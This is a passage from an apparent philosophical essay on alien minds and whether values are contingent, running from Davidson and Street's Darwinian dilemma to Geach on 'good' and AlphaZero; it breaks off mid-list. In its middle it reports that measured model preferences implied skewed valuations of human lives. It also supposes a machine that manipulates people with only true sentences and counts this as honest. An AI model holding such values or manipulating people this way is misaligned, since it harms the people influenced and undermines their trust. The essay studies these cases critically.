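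Davidson's argument applies much less to sensations than to beliefs and concepts. A bat's sonar isn't a set of sentences, so translation doesn't apply to it. If a creature that navigated by echo learned to speak and said "there is a wall three metres ahead", we could easily translate the sentence and agree with it, but we still wouldn't know how the wall seemed to the creature. If Davidson is right, any mind we can hold a conversation with shares many of our beliefs and concepts, but its form of experience could be almost anything. His argument also doesn't cover creatures without a language, which Roden's posthumans might be.

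### Finding words for strange minds

In his essay *Conscious Exotica* (2016), Murray Shanahan, a British AI researcher who also writes about consciousness, asks how people could come to talk about a conscious being very unlike themselves. Drawing on Wittgenstein, he observes that people learn to talk about minds by living together, watching what others do and adjusting their words, rather than by looking inside one another. A diver who spends months visiting an octopus may start to call it curious or wary, and other divers may come to agree. Shanahan thinks we could do something similar with much stranger beings if we could meet them in a shared world and study how they worked.

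This explains how the talk could begin, but it doesn't guarantee that it would be right. Divers might also agree about a very lifelike mechanical octopus that felt nothing. Nagel would say there is a fact about what it is like to be the octopus, whatever the divers say. Shanahan distrusts the idea of an inner world that could be independent of everything anyone might observe. Their disagreement matters most for beings that are hard to meet in the way he recommends.

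In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan asks how time and selfhood could seem to a conversational AI system if it were conscious, though he doesn't claim that such systems are. A language model produces text in separate steps, can stop for a week between messages, and can take part in thousands of conversations at once. Words like "now" and "I" fit this badly. Shanahan extends their meanings as far as he can and arrives at something like the Buddhist idea of emptiness, according to which there is no fixed self.

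A language model can also mislead us in a way that an octopus can't, because it has learned to describe feelings from a vast amount of human writing and can do so fluently whether or not it has any. Davidson's method would make such a system very easy to interpret, since it already speaks our language, but we can't infer from this what form of experience it has, or whether it has one.

### Whether one world leads to one picture

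Creatures that have never talked to each other might still come to think alike because they live in the same world. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola applied a version of this idea to AI in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), suggesting that as AI systems become larger and more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

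A *representation* here is the list of numbers a system produces for each thing it receives. Two systems represent things alike if the things that get similar lists in one system also get similar lists in the other. For example, a picture system might produce similar lists for a photograph of a lake and one of a harbour. If a text system produces similar lists for the two photographs' captions, the systems represent that pair alike.

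Huh and colleagues compared many systems in this way and found that the better language models matched the vision models more closely. They think this is because pictures and captions both reflect the same world, so a system that learns enough from either will pick up the same underlying pattern. But the match was still weak, reaching only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 would be a complete match, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

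*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) reports a later test that was more striking but narrower. The paper presents a method for converting the numbers one system uses to represent text into another system's numbers, without any examples of the same sentence in both. This would be very hard if the two systems arranged sentences in unrelated ways.

The systems in both studies learned from pictures people had taken or sentences people had written, so some of the agreement may reflect what humans notice and care about. Creatures that gathered their own evidence might agree less. More importantly, the hypothesis is about which things a system treats as similar. Bedny's blind and sighted participants reasoned about colour in similar ways, even though only some of them had ever seen it. Huh and colleagues similarly doubt that language can fully convey the experience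 of watching a total solar eclipse.

### Choosing an experience one can't picture

If neither descriptions nor shared concepts can convey a foreign experience, a person may have to decide whether to have it without knowing what it is like. The American philosopher L. A. Paul examines this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). When people choose between two holidays, they usually imagine each one, judge how good it would be, and allow for the chance that it will go badly. Paul thinks this method fails for some choices.

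L. A. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches you something you could not have learned without having it, as seeing colour for the first time would. You can't judge beforehand how good such an experience would be for you, so you can't weigh it against the alternative. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes what you care about. This adds a further difficulty, because the preferences you use to make the choice will differ from the ones you have when you live with the result.

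Paul's main example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they tell you that life as a vampire is wonderful and that a human can't understand it. But they are vampires now, and they might say this even if you, as a human, would be right to refuse. Paul thinks having a first child is similar in important ways.

The case of the blind people who learned echolocation suggests that not knowing what a new experience will be like is sometimes a less serious problem. Someone considering the course can't know exactly what it is like to hear a door by its echo, but she can read that other trainees stopped bumping into things and started going to the shops alone, and she already knows she wants to do that. People also refuse things for reasons unrelated to how they would feel. Someone who thinks it is wrong to drink people's blood can refuse to become a vampire without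 knowing what blood tastes like to one.

This kind of evidence is less helpful when the experience would change the standards people use to judge it. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, predicts that humans will rewrite their own genes and reach forms of consciousness that natural selection could never have produced. He admits that we mostly don't know what these will be like, but says we can make sure they are glorious by controlling the brain's reward system. If he is right, everyone who made the change would recommend it, probably even if they had lost something they used to value more than pleasure.

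Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like, and who they would become. This can't be the whole answer, since hardly anyone wants to discover what torture is like. A person has to know something about an experience before curiosity can be a good reason to have it. Curiosity may well be enough for the people who looked at olo, who risked little and could go back to ordinary colours. It is a weaker reason for the woman whose altered mind would run a thousand times faster than her husband's. She may be very curious, but she also wants to go on enjoying their conversations, and she can only find out whether she would still want that by risking that she wouldn't.

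## How contingent are human values, and does it matter?

A woman who wants to keep enjoying her husband's conversation values something that a creature with a different history might not value at all. Darwin gave an extreme example in *The Descent of Man* (1871). If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

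Darwin thought that people raised like hive bees would still have a conscience. In his view, any animal with strong social instincts would develop one once it became about as intelligent as we are. It would remember giving in to a brief impulse, such as hunger, at its companions' expense, and the memory would trouble it because its concern for them had outlasted the hunger. Once it had language, its companions could tell it what they expected, and habit would strengthen its wish to comply. A woman raised like a hive bee would think it her duty to kill her brothers, so she might feel guilty for sparing one. If Darwin is right, intelligent social creatures are likely to have some sense of right and wrong, but what they think right could vary enormously.

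Sidgwick remarked that a superior bee would surely want a milder way of limiting the population. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls. Another critic, Frances Power Cobbe, feared that virtue would not survive if most people accepted Darwin's theory. Darwin hoped that few people's belief in virtue was so fragile. Sidgwick was asking whether reflection can improve on the values instinct gives us, while Cobbe worried about what happens to people's values once they learn where those values came from.

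### The Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses the origin of human values to argue against moral realism. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value.
2. According to realists, some truths about value hold whatever anyone's attitudes are.
3. Either selection pushed our ancestors towards those truths, or it had nothing to do with them.
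4. If it had nothing to do with them, our values are probably mostly mistaken, because only an incredible coincidence would make them match.
5. Selection did not push our ancestors towards them, since the best explanation of our values doesn't mention such truths.
6. So if realists are right about value, our values are probably mostly mistaken.

Street finds this conclusion far-fetched and gives up realism to avoid it.

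Street's evidence for selection's influence is that people nearly everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, to return favours, and to do more for their own children than for strangers. A creature that believed the opposite would run off cliffs and attack its young, so it would leave few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem somewhat inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street thinks selection acted on cruder tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and that these later influenced the judgements humans made in words. She doesn't claim that genes fix what people believe after thinking about it. If we had evolved like lions, she suggests, a mother might not blame a male for killing her young. She admits that her evolutionary story is partly speculation and that her argument depends on it being roughly right.

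A realist might say that knowing what one has reason to do is useful, just as knowing where the tigers are is useful. Street replies that our ancestors obviously needed to notice tigers, but failing to notice the truth that parents ought to care for their children can't injure anyone in the way a tiger can. She has a simpler explanation of why people make such judgements. The judgement that one should help those who help gets people to respond to a situation in a useful way, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot stove, and it would do this whether or not it was true. Her explanation also covers values that many people now reject, such as favouring one's own group over outsiders. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the realist's explanation all fail. Realists who are less confident of this need another reply to Street.

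Evolution alone would lead us to the right values only by luck, but some hope, with Sidgwick, that reflection can correct its errors. Street answers that we have no independent way to find those errors, because we can test a judgement about value only against other judgements about value, and selection influenced those too.

Reflection can still take people a long way from their instincts. A bee-woman might notice that she hates to see her sisters suffer, find no relevant difference between them and her brothers, and decide to spare her brothers. She would have reached Sidgwick's milder solution using only values she already had. But another bee-woman could notice the same inconsistency and decide that her sisters' suffering mattered less than she had thought. Street argues that nothing guarantees that reflection will move people towards an independent truth.

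### What realists can say

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, thinks the real difficulty is explaining why our beliefs about value match truths that don't depend on us. His explanation is a kind of pre-established harmony, like that between two clocks that agree without affecting each other because the same person set them both. Enoch supposes that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, selection gave our ancestors beliefs that tended to favour something good, because those beliefs helped them survive, even though selection didn't depend on survival being good.

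Enoch has to assume that survival is good, and selection would have led us to believe this whether or not it was true. A philosopher among the bee-people could also argue, as he does, that her colony's survival is good, that selection gave her people beliefs that help the colony survive, and that they are therefore probably right about their brothers. Enoch could answer that survival is only one good among many, and that both species would have to correct their first beliefs by reasoning. That seems fair, but whether they ended up with true beliefs would then depend mostly on the reasoning, and Street has already asked what could guide it.

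Parfit complained that Street wants realists to show that evolution gave us true beliefs about value without assuming that any of those beliefs are true. He compared this to a despot who demands proof that a clock is right but forbids any assumptions about the time. Nobody could meet that demand, even if the clock were right. But if you learned that a pub landlord had set his clock without looking at another one, because he only wanted his customers to leave, you would want to check it. If there were no other clock in the world, you couldn't prove his wrong, but you would have less reason to trust it than before.

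How much the contingency of our values should lower our confidence in them depends on how likely evolution was to give us the right ones. A critic might compare the realist to a woman who insists she has won the lottery when all she knows is that she bought a ticket. Evolution might have given us any of countless consistent sets of values, and the realist claims to hold a winning one. The realist can reply that lottery tickets have equal chances because of how the draw works, but no draw settled whether pain is bad, so she doesn't have to treat "pain is bad" and "pain is good" as equally likely. She might admit that she was lucky to be born with a mind that judges well. But people who narrowly escape growing up in a cult are lucky too, and they don't have to distrust their own thinking as a result.

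This reply assumes that people may rely on how plausible a claim about value seems to them before they have any independent check on it. We probably have to allow something like this, since we can't check our most basic beliefs about the physical world from outside either. But an alien who thought torture was the highest good could defend its view the same way, and the realist would have to tell it that it had been unlucky. So the reply shows that a realist can keep her values without contradicting herself, but it gives her no new evidence that they are true.

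De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend only part of what people value, the equal concern for strangers that they attribute to reason rather than natural selection. Street thinks that detecting moral truths would take a highly specialised ability, so she finds the general idea that it is a by-product of some other ability as unlikely as the human eye arising by accident. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can deny that the ability must be so specialised, but they then have to assume that seeing the truth of Sidgwick's axiom is more like following a proof than like feeling sympathy. Even if they are right, their defence covers very little. It does not support, for example, a mother's belief that she should do more for her own children.

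Street believes that value in general depends partly on people's attitudes, including the badness of pain, which might seem a safer place for a realist to start. She asks whether a sensation has to bother someone to be a pain. If it doesn't, a patient with a broken leg could take a drug that made her enjoy her pain as other people enjoy a massage, and it would be odd to insist that the sensation still gave her a reason to stop it. If it does, the badness of pain depends partly on the attitude of the person who has it.

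A realist such as Nagel or Parfit can accept that last point. He can claim that pain is bad when it bothers someone, whatever she or anyone else *judges* about it, without claiming that it would be bad if nobody minded it. This looks like a good reply, and it brings the two sides closer, since both now trace the badness of pain to something in the sufferer. They would still disagree about a man in agony who sincerely judged that he had no reason to want the pain to end.

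Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge. He argues that realists can answer her whether a given claim about value is true or false. If it is true that pain is usually bad, for instance, creatures that evolved to hate pain got something important right. If it is false, we are badly wrong about value, so it is no objection to realism that it leads to this conclusion. But we would still like to know which situation we are in. Philosophers are still debating these questions, and Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, counts arguments like Street's as a prominent challenge to moral realism.

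Constructivists escape the dilemma because they think values come from the attitudes of creatures that value things, however those creatures got their attitudes. Street says that before life began, nothing was valuable. On her view, we can't learn whether human values are mistaken from the fact that they are contingent. But her view also implies that a bee-woman whose attitudes were consistent would really have reason to kill her brothers.

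### What sixty societies agree about

Values might vary little among humans even if they are contingent. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked for evidence of this in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They started from the theory that morality is a set of solutions to the problems of living and working together. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, sharing disputed goods fairly, and respecting other people's property.

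The three of them searched anthropologists' accounts of sixty societies around the world and recorded whether people treated each behaviour as good or bad. They found 962 such judgements, and all but one were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk islands in Micronesia, where people could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone.

This is good evidence that human societies couldn't approve of just anything, but weaker evidence that they agree about what to do. The accounts didn't cover every behaviour for every society, and anthropologists may have used their own moral vocabulary to describe what they saw. People who admire both bravery and fairness can also rank them differently, or disagree about who deserves fair treatment. The bee-people kill their brothers to help their group, so they would probably approve of most of the list.

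The study also cannot show what a non-human mind would value. All sixty societies are human, and humans have long childhoods and depend on one another for food and safety. Street would expect them to agree about cooperation because creatures that cooperated left more descendants. Nagel or Korsgaard could say that all sixty had reasoned their way to part of the truth. We would need minds with a different history to tell these explanations apart.

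People who study the risks of AI disagree about how contingent kindness is, where kindness means caring at least slightly about what weaker creatures want. Some think human kindness resulted from many accidents. Our ancestors had to trade favours, couldn't keep exact accounts of who owed what, lived mostly among relatives, and used their own feelings to guess what others felt. On this view, a mind without that history would be very unlikely to be kind. Others answer that humans are the only minds of this sort anyone has observed, and they turned out to be somewhat kind, so we should expect some kindness in other minds.

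The list of accidents explains how kindness arose in us, but it may be able to arise in other ways. Eyes, for example, have evolved many times, in animals as different as squid and spiders. But our species is a single example of kindness, which is very little evidence, and we would hardly be having this discussion in the same way if we had turned out entirely indifferent.

### Minds raised on human writing

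Language models have a different history from ours, although not an independent one. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that living things have goals because they must keep repairing and feeding themselves or die. An animal spits out a bitter berry because ancestors that swallowed such berries tended to be poisoned. A language model has no body to keep alive, so in his view it has no drives of its own. But it absorbs human values, along with knowledge, from the human writing it learns from. Heylighen thinks it needs these values, because a mind with no sense of what matters would have far too many possibilities to consider. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

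This explains why a model would have to know a great deal about what people value. It doesn't establish that the model will act on those values, and Heylighen offers no measurements to show that it will. Carlsmith uses the same distinction in an essay on whether AI systems are too alien to be safe. He thinks it matters that models learn concepts such as honesty early in their training. Evolution could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. Engineers who want an honest model can at least start with one that already has the concept of honesty. Even so, Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that if we really understood what motivates these systems, we would find it very strange.

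In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure what models prefer by having them choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving some lives. They then worked out the scale of values that best fitted the choices. Larger models chose more consistently than smaller ones, and some of the values were ones that few people would defend. For example, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives.

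These numbers may reflect the questions as much as the model. A person who had to choose between one stranger's life and another's might refuse or toss a coin, but a model that must pick an answer can show a preference that affects nothing else it does. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to questions about values often changed when only the format of the question changed. A model can therefore answer hundreds of questions consistently in one format and seem to have different preferences in another. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the specific figures may no longer hold.

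If the odd values seen in models are real, a mind can learn nearly everything it knows from human writing and still end up valuing things that hardly any of the writers valued. But agreement between models and humans would be poor evidence that every mind tends towards the same values, because the models could have picked up those values from human writing.

### Extending a value to new cases

Suppose someone did manage to give a machine exactly our values. It might still come to disagree with us as it met situations that nobody had met before. Carlsmith argues for this in an essay on what he calls human-like philosophy. (He works at the AI company Anthropic, but writes there only for himself.)

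People learn what a word like "honest" or "wrong" means from a limited range of cases, and then have to decide how it applies elsewhere. Philosophers do this deliberately, by proposing a general principle, comparing it with their intuitions about particular cases, and adjusting one or the other until they fit. Carlsmith gives the example of using pigs in medical experiments. People may disagree about whether this is morally acceptable because they have different values, or because they started with the same values and refined them differently. He thinks there may be no single correct way to refine them. We might still care very much that it is done in *our* way, even though we couldn't describe it.

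If this is right, the way humans develop their values is contingent, as well as the values they start with. Darwin's bee-people start with different values from ours, while Carlsmith's machine could start with ours and develop them differently. Teaching it to develop them as we do would then be less like teaching it physics and more like bringing up a child in a particular culture. Carlsmith's example is a machine that has a concept slightly different from honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and develops it by a method slightly different from human philosophy, "schmilosophy".

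A schmonest machine might behave just as an honest one would in every ordinary case, never forging a receipt or lying about where it had been. But suppose it knew which true sentences, in which order, would get you to give up your religion. Humans developed their ideas about honesty among people who couldn't do this to one another, so those ideas may not settle whether saying those sentences would be dishonest. After long thought, you might decide that it would be a kind of manipulation, while the machine, after thinking just as long, might decide that anyone who says only true things is being schmonest and that this is all that matters.

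Carlsmith doesn't think every difference of this kind is dangerous. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest whenever it matters, and a machine that is wrong about whether a hot dog is a sandwich does little harm. He worries most about questions like what counts as manipulation, where the machine may be better than we are at influencing people and we may not understand the case well enough to correct it. A very intelligent machine would presumably know how humans would extend the concept, but it might not be motivated to extend it the same way.

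He leaves open how much of philosophy is contingent in this way. Looking for simple principles and avoiding contradictions also work well in science, where different kinds of mind might well come to agree. Those habits rule out some ways of extending a concept, but they probably allow many others. This is awkward for Street as well as for realists. If two people with the same judgements can scrutinise them in different but equally good ways, Street has to specify whose way settles what they have reason to do.

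### How far humans agree with one another

People who worry about alien values often speak of "human values" as a single set. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith asks what happens if we apply the same worry to humans. He starts from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that value is *fragile*, meaning that something very powerful with goals almost but not quite like ours could create a future that was nearly worthless to us. For instance, a machine that lacked only our dislike of boredom might fill the universe with one wonderful experience, repeated for ever.

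Carlsmith says some of his friends would be happy with that. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends are about as dangerous as a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, although they are human and share much of his upbringing and habits of thought. People who want as much happiness as possible and people who want only to prevent suffering usually give to the same charities, but with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track and then separate, so the choice of line doesn't matter to a passenger who gets off before the split.

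If any small difference in values is enough to ruin the future, a person shouldn't trust even her own later self, because reading a book or falling in love might change her values slightly. Carlsmith treats this conclusion as a reason to doubt the assumptions behind it, especially the assumption that someone will gain complete control and push one set of values as far as it will go. He thinks many humans would do far better with such power than the paperclip machine would.

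The sixty societies in Curry's study agree about how to handle problems they have all faced, such as feeding children, settling quarrels and defending themselves. None has had to decide how to use the resources of a galaxy. Their agreement makes it reasonable to expect people to get along in familiar circumstances, but not to expect them to want the same things once they have far more power. This also makes the difference between a human stranger and an artificial mind one of degree. The stranger probably shares more of our starting values, and we know more about how people change their minds.

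### Keeping a value one might not have had

Cobbe feared that people would stop caring about virtue once they learned how they came to care about it. The American philosopher Richard Rorty thought they could know this and still care. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), he describes a person he calls an *ironist*. She has lasting doubts about the words she uses to justify her life, because other people's words have impressed her too. She realises that no argument in her own words can remove these doubts, and she doesn't think her words are closer to reality than anyone else's. She worries that her upbringing may have made her the wrong kind of person, but she has no neutral standard for judging this.

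Rorty's favourite ironist is also a liberal, his term for someone who thinks cruelty is the worst thing people do. She knows she would probably think otherwise if she had been born in another century, and she can't prove her view to someone who doesn't share it. Rorty held that people could live by such a belief, and even die for it, while knowing it was a product of historical accident.

In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline* (2000), Williams agreed with Rorty that our values have a contingent history, but thought Rorty's ironist had not fully accepted this. We can tell the history of science as a story in which the later theory won because it explained more, by standards that supporters of the earlier theory could recognise. A liberal who discovers that there is no such story about her liberalism may feel she is making do with second best. Williams questioned why she should, since the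 past that made her outlook also made her. She was never a mind without a history, choosing freely among all possible outlooks, so she can hold hers as her own without the ironist's doubts.

Many values seem to survive the discovery that they are contingent. A man who loves his daughter doesn't love her less when he reflects that he would have had a different child if he had married someone else. He never thought his love depended on her being the only child he could have had. But some values do depend on a belief about their origin or about who must share them. Subjects who obey a king because they think God chose him have good reason to stop if they learn that his grandfather paid the priests to say so. Someone who condemns cruelty partly because she thinks every rational being must condemn it will lose that reason if she becomes convinced that a rational creature with a bee's social instincts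 might not. She may still have other reasons, such as what cruelty does to people.

Williams observed that people may lose confidence in a word like "chaste" when they notice that other societies manage without it, so he can't have thought that contingency never matters. It matters when it conflicts with something the person believed about the value. What she should do then depends on how much she cares about the value for other reasons. Williams's reply to Rorty explains how she can keep her values without apologising for them, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt them, a limit he would probably have accepted. The bee-woman can say just as truthfully that her outlook is hers because of the history that made her, but that gives her brothers no reason to accept it.

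## Can anything be better across different projects?

The bee-woman's brothers have their own project of staying alive. They might tell her that it would be better to spare them. If she asks "better for what?", they can say it would be better for them, but she may not care. They can say it would be better for the colony, but she may know it wouldn't. They might then insist that sparing them would just be better.

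### Good cars and good events

The British philosopher Peter Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), argues that calling something better across different projects would mean nothing, because of how the word "good" works. Suppose you can see that a distant object is red, but not what it is, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Together you know that it is a red car. You could never discover a good car this way, with one of you noticing that it was good and the other that it was a car. "Good" is more like "big". A big flea is not a big animal, because it is only big for a flea. Geach concludes that nothing is just good or bad, only a good car, a bad knife, a good burglar and so on.

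He doesn't think this makes "good" a matter of taste. He compares it to "the square of". You can't get every number's square by multiplying by the same number, but once you pick a number, its square is fixed. Similarly, someone who knows what a knife is for can work out what makes a good one, whether or not she wants a knife.

Some nouns are too empty to supply a standard, and Geach thinks "event" is one of them. His example is the killing of Julius Caesar. It was bad for Caesar as a living creature, but it was a good end for someone who hoped to be revered as a god, and the killers may have acted well or badly. But Geach thinks it makes no sense to ask whether it was a good event. If he is right, the brothers can't say their survival would be a good event either.

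The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson developed this idea. In *On Some Ways in Which a Thing Can Be Good* (1992), she says it seems right that everything good is good in some way. For example, a dancer can be good at dancing, a hammer can be good for hammering nails, and a soup can taste good. In *Goodness and Advice*, she uses this against the view that people should bring about as much good as possible. She thinks this view gives them no advice, just as it wouldn't help to send someone to a shop to buy "the biggest" without saying the biggest what.

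Neither of them thinks that goodness always depends on someone's project. Geach says that everyone has to choose how to act, so whether something is a good or bad *human act* should matter to everyone, whatever else they want. A good chess move need not be a good human act, for instance if the player has left a baby locked in a hot car. He hopes to work out what a good human act is from what human beings are. But this would not help anyone compare a human life with a visitor's. Each life might go well or badly for that kind of creature, but "creature" may be nearly as empty a word as "event", so it may not provide a standard for comparing the two.

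### The defence of "better full stop"

Geach's test shows how "good" works in front of a noun, but it might also have another use. Pigden's *Geach on 'Good'* gives the example of someone who thinks a nuclear missile is evil but admits that it is an excellent missile. Geach could say that she means it is a bad weapon or a bad artefact. But it is a superb weapon, and "artefact" seems too empty to supply a standard by which it is bad. She seems to mean simply that it is bad.

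*Is anything just plain good?* (Almotahari and Hosein, 2014) discusses a similar case with the word "famous". A woman can be a famous stamp collector, because other stamp collectors have heard of her, without being famous. Muhammad Ali, however, was famous full stop. If English turned out not to have a word for being good full stop, philosophers could invent one, as physicists do when ordinary words aren't precise enough.

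The most thorough defence is Cosker-Rowland's *In defence of good simpliciter* (2015), where "simpliciter" means "full stop". Some people think democracy is good only because of what it does for citizens, while others think it is also good apart from that. Some think it is good to punish a murderer even if nobody benefits. They may be wrong, but if Geach is right, they are talking nonsense or not really disagreeing with their opponents. Cosker-Rowland argues that we need a strong reason to accept this, and that nobody has provided one.

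Geach suspected that philosophers who give "good" an extra meaning turn it into a word like "bank", which means two unrelated things. Cosker-Rowland answers that all uses of "good" concern reasons. If something is good full stop, everyone has a reason to respond to it positively, for example by wanting or protecting it. If something is good for Anna, everyone who cares about Anna has such a reason. If something is a good knife, anyone with reason to want a knife has such a reason.

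This seems a good answer, and it replaces a question about a word with the question of whether everyone has reason to want the same things. Nagel thinks everyone has reason to want pain to stop, while Street thinks no such reason holds for every possible agent. Cosker-Rowland doesn't try to settle this, and sets aside the view that all talk of reasons is relative to some end. The defence even allows that friendship might be good full stop *because* people would judge it good under ideal conditions. People's points of view would then explain why the claim that friendship is good was true, even though the claim didn't mention them.

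Almotahari and Hosein are not persuaded, and offer a new argument against goodness full stop:

1. If there were such a property, we could think about it.
2. If we could think about it, we could express it by saying something like "pleasure is good".
3. If we could do that, we could also use "good" in the same sense in front of a noun, as in "a good car".
4. But we can't, as Geach's test shows.
5. So there is no such property.

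The third step seems the weakest. "Asleep" expresses a property, though we can't say "an asleep dog". Almotahari and Hosein could reply that "good", unlike "asleep", does go in front of nouns. But "good" and "bad" already have another use there, which is to rate a thing as one of its kind. Pigden points out that someone who thinks a missile is evil would avoid calling it "a bad missile", because people would think she meant that it might miss.

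Part of the dispute may also rest on a misunderstanding of G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher whose view Thomson attacks. Tucker argues in *Simply Good* that Thomson refutes the idea of a single property shared by everything that is good in any way, from toasters to friends. Tucker thinks this property would be absurd anyway, since a thing that was good in no way would be a good counterexample, and so good in some way. Moore needed only the kind of goodness that depends on a thing's own nature, and Tucker thinks Thomson's argument does not affect it.

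Pigden himself doesn't believe that anything is good in Moore's sense. He compares the idea to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from things as they burned. What the chemists said made sense, but phlogiston didn't exist. So the brothers can probably mean something when they say "it would just be better", but they can't learn from grammar whether it is true.

### Four ways of running a fishery

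Even without an answer to that question, people with different projects can sometimes agree about what is better. Suppose a village wants to catch plenty of fish and preserve its craft of building and sailing wooden boats. It has four ways of running its fishery, and it scores each out of ten on both aims.

| Way of fishing | Catch | Craft |
|---|---|---|
| A: a few neglected wooden boats | 3 | 3 |
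| B: well-kept wooden boats with modern nets | 6 | 6 |
| C: one large steel trawler | 8 | 1 |
| D: wooden boats with handmade nets | 2 | 9 |

B beats A on both aims, so anyone who cares about the catch, the craft or both should prefer B, even if the villagers disagree about how much each aim matters. This doesn't make B better regardless of what someone wants. Someone who mainly wanted the harbour to herself might prefer A, because its boats are usually broken.

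The villagers can't rank B, C and D without deciding how much each aim matters. Let *w* be the weight on the catch, between 0 and 1, so that the craft gets the remaining 1 − *w*. The total scores are:

- A: 3*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3
- B: 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6
- C: 8*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 7*w*
- D: 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*

C beats B when 1 + 7*w* is more than 6, so *w* must be above 5/7, or about 0.71. D beats B when 9 − 7*w* is more than 6, so *w* must be below 3/7, or about 0.43. B is best between these weights, and A is never best.

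Suppose Marta has debts and three children, and puts a weight of 0.8 on the catch. Jon learned to build boats from his father, and puts only 0.3 on it. Marta's scores are 6.6 for C and 6 for B, while Jon's are 6.9 for D and 6 for B. B looks like a sensible compromise because both rank it a close second. But Marta has a reason to accept a compromise only if she cares about getting on with Jon, or if fairness is a reason for her to accept it whatever she cares about.

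The arithmetic doesn't determine what *w* should be. A vote would show which weight most villagers favour, but not whether they ought to favour it. A realist, Sartre and Street could all use the same table, but they would disagree about the weight. The realist might say that there is a correct weight, or at least a range of reasonable ones, and that Marta or Jon has missed it. Sartre would say that they have to choose. Street would say that each person's weight is right if it fits the rest of that person's values.

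The calculation also assumed a common scale, on which a point for craft can be added to a point for catch. But tons of herring and apprentices who can mend a hull have no shared unit. Suppose someone rescores craft out of twenty, doubling every craft score. If *w* is one half, B used to beat D by 6 points to 5.5, but now D wins by 10 to 9, although nothing in the harbour has changed. The villagers could fix this by adjusting the weights, but only if they already knew how much craft was worth how much fish. The comparison between A and B avoids this problem because B is ahead on both aims however the villagers score them.

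### Claims that hold from every standpoint

Marta and Jon can both say that B is better than A, and so can anyone whose weight is between 0 and 1. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, uses this idea to explain how morality could be objective even if it depends on what people value. A judgement is *standpoint-invariant* if it follows from people's values however much those values differ. Hopster starts from Street's constructivism, so such a judgement is true for each person because it follows from that person's own values.

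On this account objectivity comes in degrees. "B is better than C" holds for every weight below 5/7, and "C is better than B" only for those above it, so the first claim holds across a wider range. Hopster thinks this fits how people talk about morality. In one experiment he cites, 60 to 85 per cent of answers treated the wrongness of robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as objective, but only 15 per cent did so for early abortion. In another, the more different the two sides in a moral disagreement were, the less willing people were to say that one side must be mistaken, and they were quite relativist about aliens. These experiments are evidence of what people believe about morality, but those beliefs could be wrong.

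The width of a range of standpoints is also hard to measure. A claim that holds for weights from 0 to 5/7 need not hold for five-sevenths of the villagers, because most of them might think like Marta. Doubling the craft scores would move the boundary to 5/6. Measurement is even harder when the standpoints belong to very different minds. The claim that torture for fun is wrong holds from almost every human standpoint, but nobody knows how to count the standpoints of all possible minds.

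Hopster accepts that a perfectly consistent agent might reject even our firmest moral judgements. He suggests that in the most extreme cases it would be sensible not to regard such an agent as a *moral* agent. The bee-people could exclude us on the same grounds. Such exclusions could also make agreement too easy, since a judgement would hold from every moral standpoint partly because those who rejected it did not count.

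Some claims would hold from nearly every standpoint without any such exclusions. Accurate charts are better than inaccurate ones for Marta, for Jon, and for a saboteur who wants to sink the fleet. But the saboteur's accurate charts are bad for everyone else. Something can help with almost any project without making things better for everyone, so these claims do little to settle disputes about whose project should succeed.

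### What AlphaZero taught four champions

Chess avoids most of these difficulties because the players share an aim and can tell who has achieved it. AlphaZero is a chess program that taught itself by playing, without studying human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many of the ideas it developed closely matched human ones. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked in AlphaZero for ideas that humans didn't have and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

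When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible sequences of moves. Schut and colleagues compared the program's internal numbers along the sequence it preferred with those along worse ones. They looked for a simple pattern that was stronger throughout the preferred sequence, and treated each such pattern as a possible concept. Then they applied two filters:

- *Teachability.* They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of the concept and tested it on new examples. At this stage they dropped 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
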